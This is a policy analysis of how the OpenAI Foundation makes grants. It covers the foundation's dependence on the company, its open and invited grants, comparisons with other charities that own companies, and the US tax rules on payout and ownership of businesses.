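The restructuring agreements let the foundation rely on the company for much of its work. Under the California Department of Justice's memorandum, a Support and Services Agreement must set out the free staff, technology and day-to-day support the company owes the foundation. The foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable, and the company cannot end the agreement without the foundation's written consent.

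These terms are strong on paper. A grantmaker that bought this help could face price increases, and one that received it as a favor could lose it after funding a critic. The weakness is that nine of the eleven directors who would settle a dispute are also directors of the company.

The services agreement is not public. Not For Private Gain rates this commitment "potentially noncompliant", mainly because it found no sign of dedicated staff to oversee the company. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give California's attorney general the contract behind the Safety and Security Committee's powers, but not the services agreement. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary of its own terms includes a promise of access to the company's technology and employees, but does not cover price or who settles disputes.

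Using the company's staff for free would save the foundation very little. Twenty program officers paid in the middle of the advertised salary range would cost $5.2 million a year, about half of 1% of the foundation's planned spending, so it can easily afford to hire people who are independent of the company.

Access to models is much harder to replace. An outside group cannot buy access to a model that OpenAI has not released, however large its grant. Safety testers may also need to run a model millions of times, which is expensive even when they can buy access. The agreement is therefore most valuable where the foundation has no substitute for the company and so depends on it most.

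Tyler Whitmer, who signed Not For Private Gain's report, argued in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the Safety and Security Committee must hire its own independent staff. The foundation could apply the same principle to grants by using the company's engineers to explain a model to grantees, but having its own employees decide which grantees to recommend.

Some of the foundation's grantmaking may come to depend on AI. A job listing for *Product Manager, AI-Native Philanthropy* offers $410,000 to $510,000 to build tools that may help staff investigate applicants and match them with grants. The bottom of that range is over a third higher than the top salary the foundation advertises for its safety grantmaker. The tools could help a small team read thousands of applications. If the tools ran on OpenAI's models, the company's products would help sort proposals to test those same products,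 and people would need to check the results for bias.

### Open calls and invited grants

Any eligible group can apply for the foundation's community grants, but the foundation appears to choose the recipients itself for its larger research and health programs. The table covers its main announcements, including a health commitment that Makanju discusses in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, but excludes the $250 million set aside for AI's economic effects.

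| Money and date | How recipients were chosen | Stage at that date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $40.5 million for communities, December 2025 | Open call, 208 grants from nearly 3,000 applications | Approved |
| $9.5 million to complete the first community fund, June 2026 | Chosen by the board, according to Granted AI | Approved |
| $50 million for communities, October 2026 | Open call, 163 grants | Approved |
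| $100 million for life sciences, April 2026 | No open call known | Announced |
| More than $130 million for AI resilience, June 2026 | No open call known | Not yet final |
| $100 million for health, August 2026 | No open call known | Pledged |

Open calls account for about a fifth of this money. They let unknown groups and critics apply without an introduction, but they also waste a lot of effort, since about 93% of applicants to the first fund received nothing. OpenAI's *Supporting nonprofit and community innovation* (2025) launched the first fund's call on the company's website in August 2025, before the nonprofit had any full-time staff, so company employees presumably did much of the work.

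One fund can mix these methods. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* counts the last $9.5 million of the first fund as completing the same $50 million commitment. Granted AI, a grant search service, calls these grants "Board-directed", which suggests that the directors or staff picked the recipients without another open competition.

Invited grants are faster and make sense when few organizations can do the work. The foundation announced its first $100 million for life sciences within about a month of announcing Trefethen's appointment, too soon for an ordinary open call. Its later health commitment includes work on hepatitis C that may go through the Common Health Coalition, according to Granted AI's *A $100 Million Bet That the Discovery Was Never the Problem*. Groups representing hospitals, doctors and insurers founded the coalition, which could reach far more patients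 than a new charity.

But invitations favor people the staff already know. This is a particular risk in AI safety, where many researchers have worked for the same few companies and nonprofits. The model safety grantmaker is also supposed to identify organizations that ought to exist, find founders for them and provide their first funding. This could fill gaps, but it could also leave an organization dependent on one donor, with its progress judged by the person who helped create it.

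A short public call for testing proposals each year would reduce these risks without slowing other grants. If the staff still preferred an invited group, they could explain to the board why it was better than the applicants.

The company also makes grants that do not go through the foundation. OpenAI says the company funds and administers its program for research on AI and mental health, which offers $5,000 to $100,000 per project and up to $2 million in total. Researchers who want the foundation's protection from commercial influence need to check whether the foundation or the company is paying them.

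### Whether the grants are "product-agnostic"

The OpenAI Foundation calls its 2026 community fund "product-agnostic", meaning that recipients can use any company's AI tools or none. According to its *Supporting Communities* (2026), the fund's 163 grantees have "full autonomy" over this choice. The grant terms support the claim because the money is unrestricted, so a newsroom could spend its grant on reporters' salaries or on a subscription to Anthropic's Claude.

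The fund is less neutral about AI itself, since applicants had to show an interest in exploring how it could help them. The foundation highlights grantees such as a legal aid group testing AI for client intake and a jazz workshop planning an AI listening guide. OpenAI may gain customers when groups like these experiment, even though they don't have to choose ChatGPT. To measure this effect, the foundation could ask grantees which tools they bought and publish the totals.

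The promise also doesn't cover the rest of the foundation's giving. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* describes plans to give grantees computing power and "tokens", the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Staff will study whether such help is worth more than cash. They will deal with suppliers besides OpenAI, so the program could be neutral, but a grantee who receives only OpenAI tokens has much less choice than one who receives money.

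Who pays for those tokens also matters. Suppose a biosecurity group receives $600,000 in cash and OpenAI tokens with a list price of $400,000. If the company provides the tokens free under the services agreement, the foundation can give the money it saves to someone else. If the foundation buys them, $400,000 of charitable money becomes revenue for the company. The job includes working out how the foundation will pay for its access arrangements, but the foundation has not said whether it will pay OpenAI.

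Testing OpenAI's models is an exception because the testers have to use the company's product. The testing would be neutral if they could also test rivals' models, publish the results without OpenAI's approval, and keep their access after a bad result. The foundation has not published terms that guarantee any of this.

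## How other charities that own companies make grants

Other charities have owned large companies for decades, and some keep their grants much further from company control than the OpenAI Foundation does. If separating grantmaking from the company matters as much as OpenAI's critics believe, the most separate funders should be the most willing to fund work that hurts their own companies. We found no clear example of such a grant in the five cases below, although a full search of the funders' grant lists might find one. In two of the cases, separation also protected the company from the charity, which is not why OpenAI's critics want it.

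American examples are scarce, partly because US tax law limits how much of a business a private foundation can own. Two of the five cases are therefore European.

| Charity | Shares in the company | Votes | Link between charity and company | Giving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | About 28% of Novo Nordisk | 77% | The foundation's chair also chairs the company | DKK 10.9 billion approved, DKK 7.7 billion paid |
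| Robert Bosch Stiftung, 2025 | About 94% of Bosch | None | A separate trust holds most of the votes | €198 million spent |
| Hershey trust, 2016 | 30% of Hershey | 81% | Trust directors have held seats on the company's board | Supports one school |
| Mozilla Foundation, 2023 | Owns its companies | Controls them | The companies pay the foundation royalties | $26 million spent on programs |
| California conversion charities, 1997–98 | 43%, then 33%, of WellPoint | In line with shares, up to a limit | Separate boards | $32 million in early grants by one of them |
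| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | 26% of OpenAI | Appoints the company's directors | Nine of eleven directors sit on both boards (2026) | About $41 million |

### Novo Nordisk: one board over grants and companies

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which sells the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation makes large grants, but its board is not fully independent. Critics of OpenAI hold it up as a better model, and in January 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported their view that it has a "fully independent board" and makes large, predictable grants every year.

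The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* lists ten board members and classes four of them as independent. Three others hold senior posts at companies the foundation owns or controls. The remaining three are employees of Novo Nordisk or of Novonesis, an enzyme maker in the same group. The vice chair, one of the four independent members, owns shares in Novo Nordisk.

Novo Nordisk's board became less independent in late 2025. In May, with the company struggling in its market, the board had announced that it would replace the chief executive. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016, joined the board as an observer. In October the company's chair, vice chair and five independent directors said they would leave, as Fortune (2025) reported. The foundation says this was because of disagreement over who should sit on the board in future.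 On 14 November shareholders elected Sørensen as the company's chair. The foundation controls 77% of the votes, according to Asianet Newsable, which was enough to decide the result.

The foundation said it wanted to be closer to the discussions in the company's boardroom, which is much the same argument as the one for shared directors at OpenAI. But the foundation treats the arrangement as an exception. It acknowledges in its annual report that chairing both bodies breaks the group's own governance principles, and it limits Sørensen's time in the role to two or three years. Sørensen told investors that this was "not at all a procedure and process and governance that we want", according to BioSpace. The overlap is also much smaller than OpenAI's. At the end of 2025, Sørensen was the only one of the foundation's ten board members who also sat on Novo Nordisk's board.

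The foundation's board decides the grant strategy and makes the grant decisions. The same board elects the directors of Novo Holdings, the holding company that looks after the foundation's shares and other investments, and sets the company's financial framework. The foundation says that it manages its commercial activities and its grants separately, but this is true only of the staff.

Outside experts do more to limit the board's discretion. The foundation has 22 committees with external members, 18 of which assess applications and award grants within limits the board sets. In 2025 the foundation approved DKK 3.1 billion, a little over a quarter of the total, through open competitions in which 16% of applications succeeded. The rest went to strategic and stand-alone projects, where the board consults advisory panels before it decides. The OpenAI Foundation could set up similar committees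 without replacing any of its directors.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation made 2,206 grants in 2025. It approved DKK 10.9 billion (about €1.5 billion) and paid out DKK 7.7 billion. At the end of the year, its shares in Novo Nordisk and Novonesis were worth DKK 456 billion, and Novo Holdings managed other investments worth DKK 238 billion. The payments were about 1.1% of the combined value of these holdings. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, which is about 0.6% of the value of its stake in OpenAI.

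About a third of that wealth is invested outside the two companies, and over the past ten years those other investments have produced about half of Novo Holdings' results. This may help explain why the foundation could approve a record amount in a year when its main company was in trouble and its own profit fell by a quarter. EyesOnOpenAI wants the OpenAI Foundation to diversify for the same reason.

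None of the grants that the foundation highlighted for 2025 looks likely to hurt Novo Nordisk. Several are in fields where the company sells drugs, including DKK 473 million for research on a type of heart failure linked to diabetes and obesity, and up to DKK 380 million over four years for work with the World Health Organization, mainly on chronic diseases. It is hard to say whether such grants help or hurt the company, because better prevention could leave it with fewer patients and better diagnosis could bring it more. Funding an independent trial that compared Wegovy with a competitor's drug would be a much clearer test of whether the foundation will support research that could hurt the company.

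### Bosch: the money in one place and the votes in another

Germany's Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, goes furthest in separating grants from control. It owns about 94% of the engineering company Robert Bosch GmbH, but its shares carry no votes. It passed its voting rights to a separate body, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, according to its *The Bosch Constitution*. The founder's family keeps about 7% of the votes with 0.001% of the shares, according to the charity's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020).

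The trust uses its votes to oversee the company, which pays a dividend that the charity spends on health, education and global issues such as migration and climate change. The people who choose the grants cannot choose the company's managers. According to Bosch, the trust's own instructions are to safeguard the company's long-term existence and especially its financial independence.

Bosch's trust somewhat resembles Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also helps choose a company's directors without sharing in the profits. But Anthropic's trust exists to serve a public aim, while Bosch's exists to look after the company. If OpenAI copied Bosch, the foundation would transfer its Class N shares to another body, whose decisions would depend on the instructions it was given. A body told to protect OpenAI's finances would be poorly suited to decide whether to delay a dangerous model.

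Separation limits the charity's income, because it can't vote for a larger dividend. The Robert Bosch Stiftung received €166 million from Bosch in 2025, according to its audited accounts and management report for that year (*Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht*). Bosch's parent company had made a profit of €735 million in 2024, so the charity received roughly a quarter of what its shares would have earned if the company had paid out all its profit. The charity spent €198 million on charitable purposes, partly from other income. That is about 0.6% of its share of the company's book value (assets minus debts), close to the rate the OpenAI Foundation plans. The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because book value can be far from what a buyer would pay.

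Despite their thorough legal separation, the charity and Bosch still deal with each other regularly. The charity rents its offices from the company for about €915,000 a year, and the two settle accounts through a shared clearing account. These ties are minor compared with the voting arrangements.

The Bosch arrangement may not be intended to provide the kind of independence OpenAI's critics want. The Robert Bosch Stiftung quotes Hans L. Merkle, who led the company in 1972, as saying the split would let the charity serve the public "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices as such". Merkle may have meant only that charitable work should not cast doubt on ordinary commerce. But he could also have been describing an agreement that the charity and the company would stay out of each other's affairs.

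The charity's recent work is consistent with either reading. Projects it highlighted for 2025 include a chatbot that gives health advice, a prize for a school that teaches democracy well, and a survey of attitudes to diversity. None of these threatens the business of a car parts maker. Its climate program might if it funded a campaign against combustion engines, but the charity's interest in climate change is not evidence that it has.

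### Hershey: what an attorney general changed

The Hershey trust is the best American example of a state attorney general policing the boards of a charity that controls a company. Hershey Trust Company manages an endowment for the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school in Pennsylvania. According to DuVall (2016), *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption*, the trust held 30% of the chocolate maker's shares and 81% of the votes. OpenAI's side cited Hershey as a precedent in the Musk trial, but the trust has also faced allegations of corruption and agreed to make changes.

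The two boards overlapped by design. According to the Capital Research Center, a think tank that campaigns on how foundations behave, Robert Cavanaugh had been on the trust's board since 2003 and also held one of the trust's three seats on the company's board, for which the company paid him. The paid seat gave him a personal reason to care who represented the trust at the company, in addition to any divided loyalty.

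Pennsylvania's attorney general stepped in twice at the Hershey Trust. Robert Reese, a former board member, accused the board of financial irregularities in 2011. He later withdrew the charges, but the state kept investigating. Its 2013 settlement required some changes but imposed no penalties, according to Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*. Hershey Trust Company said the attorney general's office stressed that its two-year review had not found enough evidence to establish a breach of fiduciary duty.

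Three years later, after a $23 billion attempt to take over the company had failed, the state intervened again, this time over pay, travel expenses and term limits. The new agreement required half of the trustees to leave by the end of 2017 and set ten-year term limits, pay caps and specific rules on conflicts of interest, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*.

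The agreement with the attorney general barred anyone from serving on all three related Hershey boards at once but allowed people to serve on two. FOX43 (2016) reported that the trust also kept its right to vote all its stock, including in elections of the company's directors. California and Delaware made a similar choice with OpenAI, requiring a couple of directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board and allowing the rest of the overlap.

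The Hershey trust provides almost no useful evidence about grantmaking. It supports a single school (about 1,800 pupils at the time of the first settlement), so it does not choose among outside applicants as OpenAI's foundation does. It would have no reason to fund a study of sugar and children's health, even if none of its trustees had ties to the company. The state's rules covered trustees' pay and length of service but barely addressed whether concern for the company could distort charitable spending, which is the main worry about OpenAI.

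### Mozilla: a nonprofit that owns a technology company

The Mozilla Foundation looks most like the OpenAI Foundation in its formal structure. It is a US nonprofit that owns and controls technology businesses, including the maker of the Firefox browser. It also pays people to work on the social effects of AI.

Mozilla reports that in 2023 its foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from Mozilla Corporation and related entities, and $7.8 million from donations, other foundations and government. Royalties made up about 70% of this income. The foundation spent $26 million on its main programs: $17.2 million on fellowships and awards for people working on subjects such as public policy, ethics and art, $6.2 million on campaigns and events, and $2.6 million on research and efforts to bring it into public debate.

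Neither Mozilla's foundation nor the OpenAI Foundation has much financial reason to provoke its company. Mozilla's foundation depends on a yearly payment from its company, so a grant that damaged Firefox might soon shrink the budget for the next grants. The OpenAI Foundation has a vast holding of shares and could easily absorb a bad year, but a fall in the share price would cost it far more in dollars than a smaller payment would cost Mozilla's foundation.

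The Mozilla Foundation publishes its bylaws, conflict-of-interest policy, tax returns and audited accounts on its *Annual Reports and Financials* page. OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its own conflict policy by September 2026. A published policy lets rejected applicants check what the rules were, though it does not prove that directors follow them.

Criticism of technology companies by the Mozilla Foundation's fellows would be weak evidence that the foundation funds work that could hurt Mozilla. The fellows may well produce such criticism, since the foundation's overall focus is "trustworthy AI", but much of it would be about Mozilla's larger competitors, and it could even help a company that sells itself as the responsible alternative. A grant to find privacy flaws in Firefox, with a promise that the researchers could publish whatever they found, would be much stronger evidence.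 Similarly, if the OpenAI Foundation funds critical studies of AI in general but few of ChatGPT, those grants will be weak evidence that it is willing to fund work that could hurt OpenAI.

The difference in size also weakens this comparison. The minimum the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend in one year is almost 40 times what Mozilla's foundation spent on its programs in 2023. A staff and board that can carefully review a few dozen fellowships might not be able to review that much grantmaking as carefully.

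### California: separate boards, and a slow exit from the shares

EyesOnOpenAI takes insurer conversions from the 1990s as its model. In the largest, Blue Cross of California moved its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint.

State regulators approved Blue Cross's restructuring in 1993 without any formal transfer to charity, according to Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* (2013). In 1994 the state's Department of Corporations decided that this had not protected the nonprofit's assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million, the department refused, and after further negotiation Blue Cross agreed to give up all its assets, including its 80% stake in WellPoint. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) reported a plan for two charities with a combined endowment of about $3 billion. They became the California Endowment and the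 California HealthCare Foundation.

According to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), regulators hired independent consultants to advise on the value of the assets and the governance of the new charities. A group of executive search firms helped select the California Endowment's board, so the choice of directors was not left to the company. No similar process took place at OpenAI, where the existing board stayed in charge.

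#### How quickly the shares went

Separate directors did not mean a quick sale. In June 1997, about a year after the conversion, the California HealthCare Foundation still owned 43% of WellPoint. In April 1998 it planned to sell 7 million shares for about $470 million, which would leave it with 33%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shareholder Selling 10% of WellPoint Stock* (1998). At that price the remaining shares were worth around $1.5 billion. Nearly two years in, then, a charity with its own board was still the largest shareholder in the insurer it came from. (The earlier drop from 80% to 43% is a poor guide to the pace of selling, because a holder's percentage also falls when a company issues new shares.)

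The California HealthCare Foundation's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997) set a timetable for reducing the foundation's direct control of WellPoint's votes. The foundation could keep up to 50% of the votes until May 1999 and up to 20% until May 2001, with a further limit after that. It had to place any shares above the limit with a trustee, who would vote them. The foundation would still collect the dividends and could order the trustee to sell the shares. In elections, the trustee had to back candidates chosen through WellPoint's own nomination process. On most other questions, the trustee had to split its votes in the same proportions as the other stockholders.

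The foundation could still cast all its own votes when it held 43%, and later 33%. If it had held 33% when the limit fell in May 1999, it would have had to hand over 13 of those percentage points.

The timetable was set because the national association that owns the Blue Cross name would license it to WellPoint only if the company was independent of any dominant shareholder, which the foundation was. Unlike the safeguards OpenAI's critics want, which would protect the charity, this agreement protected the company. The foundation accepted it because the Blue Cross name made its shares more valuable.

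The agreement states that the foundation wanted its investment to be "as valuable as possible so long as such investment is maintained". Its directors owed nothing to WellPoint's other stockholders, but this financial interest would have given them a reason to hesitate before funding, say, a study of how often the insurer refused to pay claims. Selling the shares would remove that reason, but a separate board alone would not.

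#### What the new charities paid for

The California Endowment started with $900 million. In its first months of grantmaking it gave out $32 million through 147 grants, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. The heads of the new charities described themselves as guarding their money like misers, but The California Endowment still gave out about 3.6% of its initial sum in less than a year, a much faster start than the OpenAI Foundation's. It now reports more than $3 billion in assets, so the early grants did not exhaust its money.

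In the five cases, the closest thing to a grant against the company's interests is the California HealthCare Foundation's health news service, which covered the insurer under its later name, Anthem Blue Cross. One item, California Healthline's *Anthem Blue Cross’ Early Years Spent as Not-for-Profit*, pointed readers to a radio report on the insurer's charitable past and disclosed that the insurer's conversion had funded the foundation. The item is short and neutral, so it is hardly hostile. But a funder that pays for regular news about an industry gives up some control over what people learn about its old company, and the OpenAI Foundation's grants to local newsrooms could work the same way.

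### Why these cases settle little about OpenAI

None of the five charities has to decide whether its company's next product is too dangerous to release. Drug regulators demand evidence about Novo Nordisk's medicines before patients can buy them, so it matters less whether the Novo Nordisk Foundation would fund a trial that could reflect badly on them. Outside testing of AI models is much less established, and some of it might not happen without a grant from the OpenAI Foundation. Grantmaking arrangements that work for the owner of a browser or chocolate company may therefore fail at the OpenAI Foundation, where it may be worth having structures that look unnecessary elsewhere.

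A handful of cases also cannot show that a funder's structure caused its choices. Bosch's charity and Mozilla's differ in country, law, age, wealth and purpose as well as in who votes the shares. The lack of hostile grants could mean that directors turn them down, that staff never propose them, that researchers don't ask for them, or that the charity's founding purpose rules them out.

Researchers could learn more by following one funder through a change in its structure, and they can now do this with the Novo Nordisk Foundation. It publishes the name of every grant recipient and the amount, so researchers could compare the years before Sørensen became the company's chair with the two or three years after. They could look for fewer grants to people who study the side effects of Novo Nordisk's drugs, or more in fields where the company plans to sell. They would still have to separate Sørensen's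 influence from the effect of the company's slump. Novo Nordisk expected its sales to fall by 4% to 12% in 2026, and a foundation that expects less income may change its grants whoever is chair.

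## What US law requires the foundation to spend

Because the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, US law sets no minimum for its yearly giving. A private foundation with the same wealth would generally have to pay out about 5% of its investments each year, which could come to more than $8 billion. It would also face a limit on business ownership that might force it to give up control of OpenAI. Whether a charity like this one is a public charity or a private foundation depends mainly on where its income comes from, not on how rich it is or who sits on its board.

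### The test the foundation passes

When the nonprofit changed its name in October 2025, some commentators speculated that it had become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* (2026), explains how and why it still qualifies as a public charity. The nonprofit's 2024 tax return uses the public support test in section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the Internal Revenue Code. To pass, a charity normally needs at least a third of its support to come from the public or from government. The calculation covers five years and has three steps:

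1. Add up the gifts the charity received.
2. Subtract the part of each donor's gifts that exceeds 2% of the charity's total support. Gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities are exempt from this cap.
3. Divide the result by total support, which includes gifts, interest and dividends but not gains from selling investments.

From 2020 to 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit received $7.69 million in gifts and $1.18 million in investment income, so 86.75% of its support counted as public. It subtracted no gifts for exceeding the 2% cap, about $177,000 per donor. Since it received more than $5 million in 2023, most of that money probably came from other public charities or many smaller donors.

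The IRS, the federal tax agency, explained in *Implementation of Form 990* (2011) that the test is meant to ensure that a charity is "not funded by a small number of large donors". That purpose fits the foundation poorly now, because the nonprofit received only $4,433 in gifts in 2024 and almost all of its wealth is in shares of one company. It can still pass because the test measures income. A rise in the value of shares isn't income until the owner sells them, and the test excludes the gain even after a sale.

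### How the foundation could stop passing

If the foundation received no new gifts in 2025 or 2026, about $9 million in interest and dividends over the two years would push its public support below a third. It could earn that much by holding $225 million in cash at 4% for one year, and a foundation that plans to spend $1 billion a year could easily hold that amount.

The foundation's public support percentage also depends on how it funded its 2025 grants. It started that year with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million in grants, according to the tax filing described in Slashdot's excerpt. If it paid all of those grants before the year ended, it needed roughly $27 million more. Public support would stay at about 82% if the foundation raised that money by selling shares, but would fall to about 15% if the company paid it as a dividend, or 17% if the company donated it. Taylor's testimony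 that the foundation could finance its work by selling shares suggests the 82% figure.

A charity with public support between 10% and a third can still qualify as a public charity if other facts show that the public remains involved in its affairs. Treasury rules count a board that represents broad public interests as evidence of this involvement. A board with nine company directors among its eleven members would be weak evidence.

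Under IRS rules, a charity that passes the test in one year keeps its status through the next year, even if it fails the test that year. If the foundation failed in both 2025 and 2026, it would owe the private foundation tax on investment income from the start of 2026, and the rest of the private foundation rules would apply from the start of 2027.

The problem will get harder in 2028, when the $5 million in gifts from 2023 drops out of the five-year calculation. Suppose the foundation then earns $40 million a year in interest, or $200 million over five years. It would need another $100 million in qualifying gifts for those gifts to make up a third of the $300 million total. Under the 2% cap, only $6 million from each ordinary donor would count, so the foundation would need at least 17 donors, even if each gave that much. It might struggle to find them because it is already the richest charity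 in the country.

The foundation could avoid some of this by selling shares only when a grant is due, which would keep its interest income low. It could also ask other public charities for gifts, or try to qualify as a public charity in another way, for example as an organization that supports others.

### How the two sets of rules differ

The table compares the main federal rules. The section numbers refer to the Internal Revenue Code.

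| Subject | Private foundation | Public charity such as the OpenAI Foundation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly payout | About 5% of investment assets, with a 30% tax on any shortfall (section 4942) | No minimum |
| Deals with insiders | Ban on most deals with directors, major donors, and their families and companies, even at a fair price (section 4941) | Deals allowed at a fair price, with taxes on any excess benefit (section 4958) |
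| Business ownership | Usually no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, counting insiders' shares (section 4943) | No general limit |
| Risky investments | 10% yearly tax on investments that jeopardize the charity's purpose (section 4944) | No equivalent tax |
| Investment income | 1.39% tax, including on gains from selling shares (section 4940) | No tax in most cases |
| Grant supervision | Extra checks and reports for grants to most recipients other than public charities; no spending on lobbying (section 4945) | No equivalent checks; limited lobbying allowed |

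The rules on insiders differ most between private foundations and public charities when a deal is fair. Suppose a director sells the charity a building worth $8 million for exactly that price. If the charity were a private foundation, the director would owe a 10% tax, or $800,000, for each year until the two sides undid the sale. A public charity could buy the building at that price without penalty. If it paid $10 million, the director would have to repay the $2 million excess benefit and pay a 25% tax on it, or $500,000. A director who failed to repay in time would owe a further 200% tax, or $4 million.

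Under the stricter rule, the OpenAI Foundation could not buy OpenAI tokens for its grantees, even at a discount, if it were a private foundation and the company counted as an insider. The company could become an insider by becoming a major donor to the foundation. The foundation could still accept free tokens. This would settle one open question about its plan to supply grantees with computing power, because charitable money could no longer become revenue for the company.

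Neither rule would stop a director from protecting the company by voting against a grant, because both apply only to transactions with insiders and benefits to them.

### What a 5% payout would come to

By the simplest calculation, 5% of the $167 billion the foundation held at the end of 2025 is $8.35 billion a year. That is about 200 times the $41 million it awarded in 2025 and more than eight times the $1 billion minimum it planned to spend in the year from March 2026.

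This comparison makes the foundation's 2025 giving look worse than it was, mainly because the restructuring did not close until 28 October. The payout rule adjusts for assets held for only part of a year. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Value counted | 5% payout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year-end 2025 stake, as if held all year | $167 billion | $8.35 billion |
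| Ordinary shares without the rights to more, as if held all year | $140.2 billion | $7.01 billion |
| Year-end 2025 stake, adjusted for 65 days of ownership | $29.7 billion | $1.49 billion |
| A stake of $200 billion, roughly its value in May 2026, held all year | $200 billion | $10 billion |

The adjusted figure of about $1.5 billion is the fairest estimate for 2025, although it leaves out the value of the nonprofit's interest in the old business before the restructuring. A private foundation has until the end of the following year to pay out the required amount. If the OpenAI Foundation were one, it would have had until 31 December 2026, so its small grants in 2025 would not have broken the rule.

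The foundation might still have missed the deadline. According to a summary of the New York Times report published on 4 December 2026 by ITHome, a Chinese technology site, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid several hundred million dollars. The payout rule generally counts money when a foundation pays it, not when the board approves it, though reasonable administrative costs also count. On these figures, the foundation would probably have fallen short by less than $1.5 billion, much less than the simple calculation gives.

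But the gap could grow quickly. The payout for 2026 would be based on a full year of ownership, so a stake worth $200 billion would require a payout of $10 billion by the end of 2027. Nobody can calculate the exact sum in advance because it depends on the share price. A private foundation usually values shares in an unlisted company once a year, but it averages the monthly prices of shares that trade on a stock exchange. If OpenAI went public, a rise or fall in its share price would affect the foundation's payout more gradually.

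### Why private foundation status could end the foundation's control

Congress limited private foundations' ownership of businesses in 1969 to stop people from keeping control of a company by moving it into a foundation, according to the IRS. The limit has no exception for cases like OpenAI's, where the charity came first and created the business.

Section 4943 of the *Internal Revenue Code* generally lets a private foundation and its insiders hold a combined 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35% when someone unconnected to the foundation has effective control of the company, which is not the case at OpenAI. A foundation over the limit owes 10% of the value of its excess holdings each year, and another 200% if it hasn't sold them by the end of the tax period. The IRS can cancel the 10% tax if the foundation had a reasonable cause and sold the excess in time, according to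 *Taxes on excess business holdings*.

How much stock the OpenAI Foundation would have to sell depends on which of its shares count as voting stock. If only the ordinary shares counted, its 26% stake would exceed the limit by at least six percentage points. It would have to sell about $32 billion of shares at their end-2025 value, and more if its directors or major donors also owned voting stock.

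But Treasury regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and at OpenAI the Class N shares carry that power. By that measure, the foundation has all the votes. It would have to give most of its power over the company's board to someone else, though it could probably keep its ordinary shares as nonvoting stock. That would leave it in much the same position as the Robert Bosch Stiftung. Critics who care most about the grants might accept that outcome, but Not For Private Gain would see it as close to the worst possible one.

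The foundation might have time to sell its excess shares. A private foundation that goes over the limit because of a gift has five years to sell, and the IRS can allow five more if the gift is unusually large and complex. To get the extra time, it must send the IRS and its state attorney general a plan for selling. But this rule refers to a change in a foundation's holdings, so it may not cover a charity whose tax status changes while its shares stay the same.

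#### An argument that could remove both limits

The ownership limit has an exception that OpenAI might be able to use. The limit does not apply to a "functionally related business", meaning one whose work itself advances the charity's purpose, apart from any money it earns. A hospital's laboratory is an example. Under Treasury rules, a private foundation also excludes its shares in such a business when calculating its 5% payout. If OpenAI's company qualified, the foundation could become a private foundation, keep all its shares and still owe almost no payout.

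OpenAI has already provided some support for this argument. In its 2024 tax return, the nonprofit lists the company's work among its own accomplishments, including early research on the video model Sora and the free release of the reasoning model o1-mini. The nonprofit also states that every related organization is legally bound to pursue the mission.

The argument has a serious weakness, because selling AI subscriptions to banks looks much like ordinary commerce. Taylor also describes the foundation's shares as a way to pay for philanthropy, which makes them sound more like an endowment than part of the charity's own work. Still, the argument matters to anyone who wants the foundation reclassified so that it has to spend more, because they could win the reclassification and still not get the larger payout.

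### The exception for wholly owned companies

Since 2018, section 4943(g) has let a private foundation own an entire company if it meets strict conditions. The actor Paul Newman's foundation, which owns the food company Newman's Own, campaigned for the change. Fox and Headley concluded in *Newman's Own Exception to Excess Business Holdings Rule* that the conditions worked for Newman's Own but might be impossible for other foundations to meet. The table applies the conditions to OpenAI as it stood in December 2026.

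| Condition | Whether OpenAI would meet it |
| --- | --- |
| The foundation holds all the voting stock | Yes, if only the Class N shares count; otherwise no |
| It did not buy its stake | Probably, since the stake came from the restructuring, but the warrant's full terms are not public |
| The company pays all its net operating income to the foundation | Not in a profitable year, unless other investors agreed to receive none of it |
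| No major donor, or relative of one, works for the company, and none owes it money | Not publicly known |
| Most foundation directors are not directors or officers of the company | No; only two of eleven meet this description |

Under the income condition, the company could keep a reasonable reserve before paying its income to the foundation, and it would owe nothing in a year without profit. But OpenAI's other investors own about 74% of the company and are unlikely to accept a rule that sends all its profit to the foundation.

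When Congress let a private foundation own a whole company, it required that most of the foundation's directors not be directors or officers of the company. Of the conditions in section 4943, this one is the most relevant to the debate over OpenAI because it comes closest to the critics' demand for separate directors.

Four of the nine dual directors on the eleven-member board would have to give up their company seats to meet the condition. Six directors would then serve only the foundation, enough for a quorum even if the other five left the room during a vote on testing OpenAI's models. The rule would therefore solve the quorum problem without a special grants committee.

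The condition would still allow five dual directors to stay and vote, and it does not stop a foundation director from owning shares in the company or working for one of its suppliers. It applies only to private foundations that use the exception, so it gives nobody a legal claim against the OpenAI Foundation today.

### What binds the foundation instead

As a public charity, the OpenAI Foundation must operate for charitable purposes under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. The IRS has held since 1964 that a charity's work should be "commensurate in scope" with its financial resources. This is the closest thing to a payout rule for public charities, but the IRS has never set a percentage. The foundation could also argue that overseeing the company is part of its charitable work, and that its grants alone therefore don't measure all of that work.

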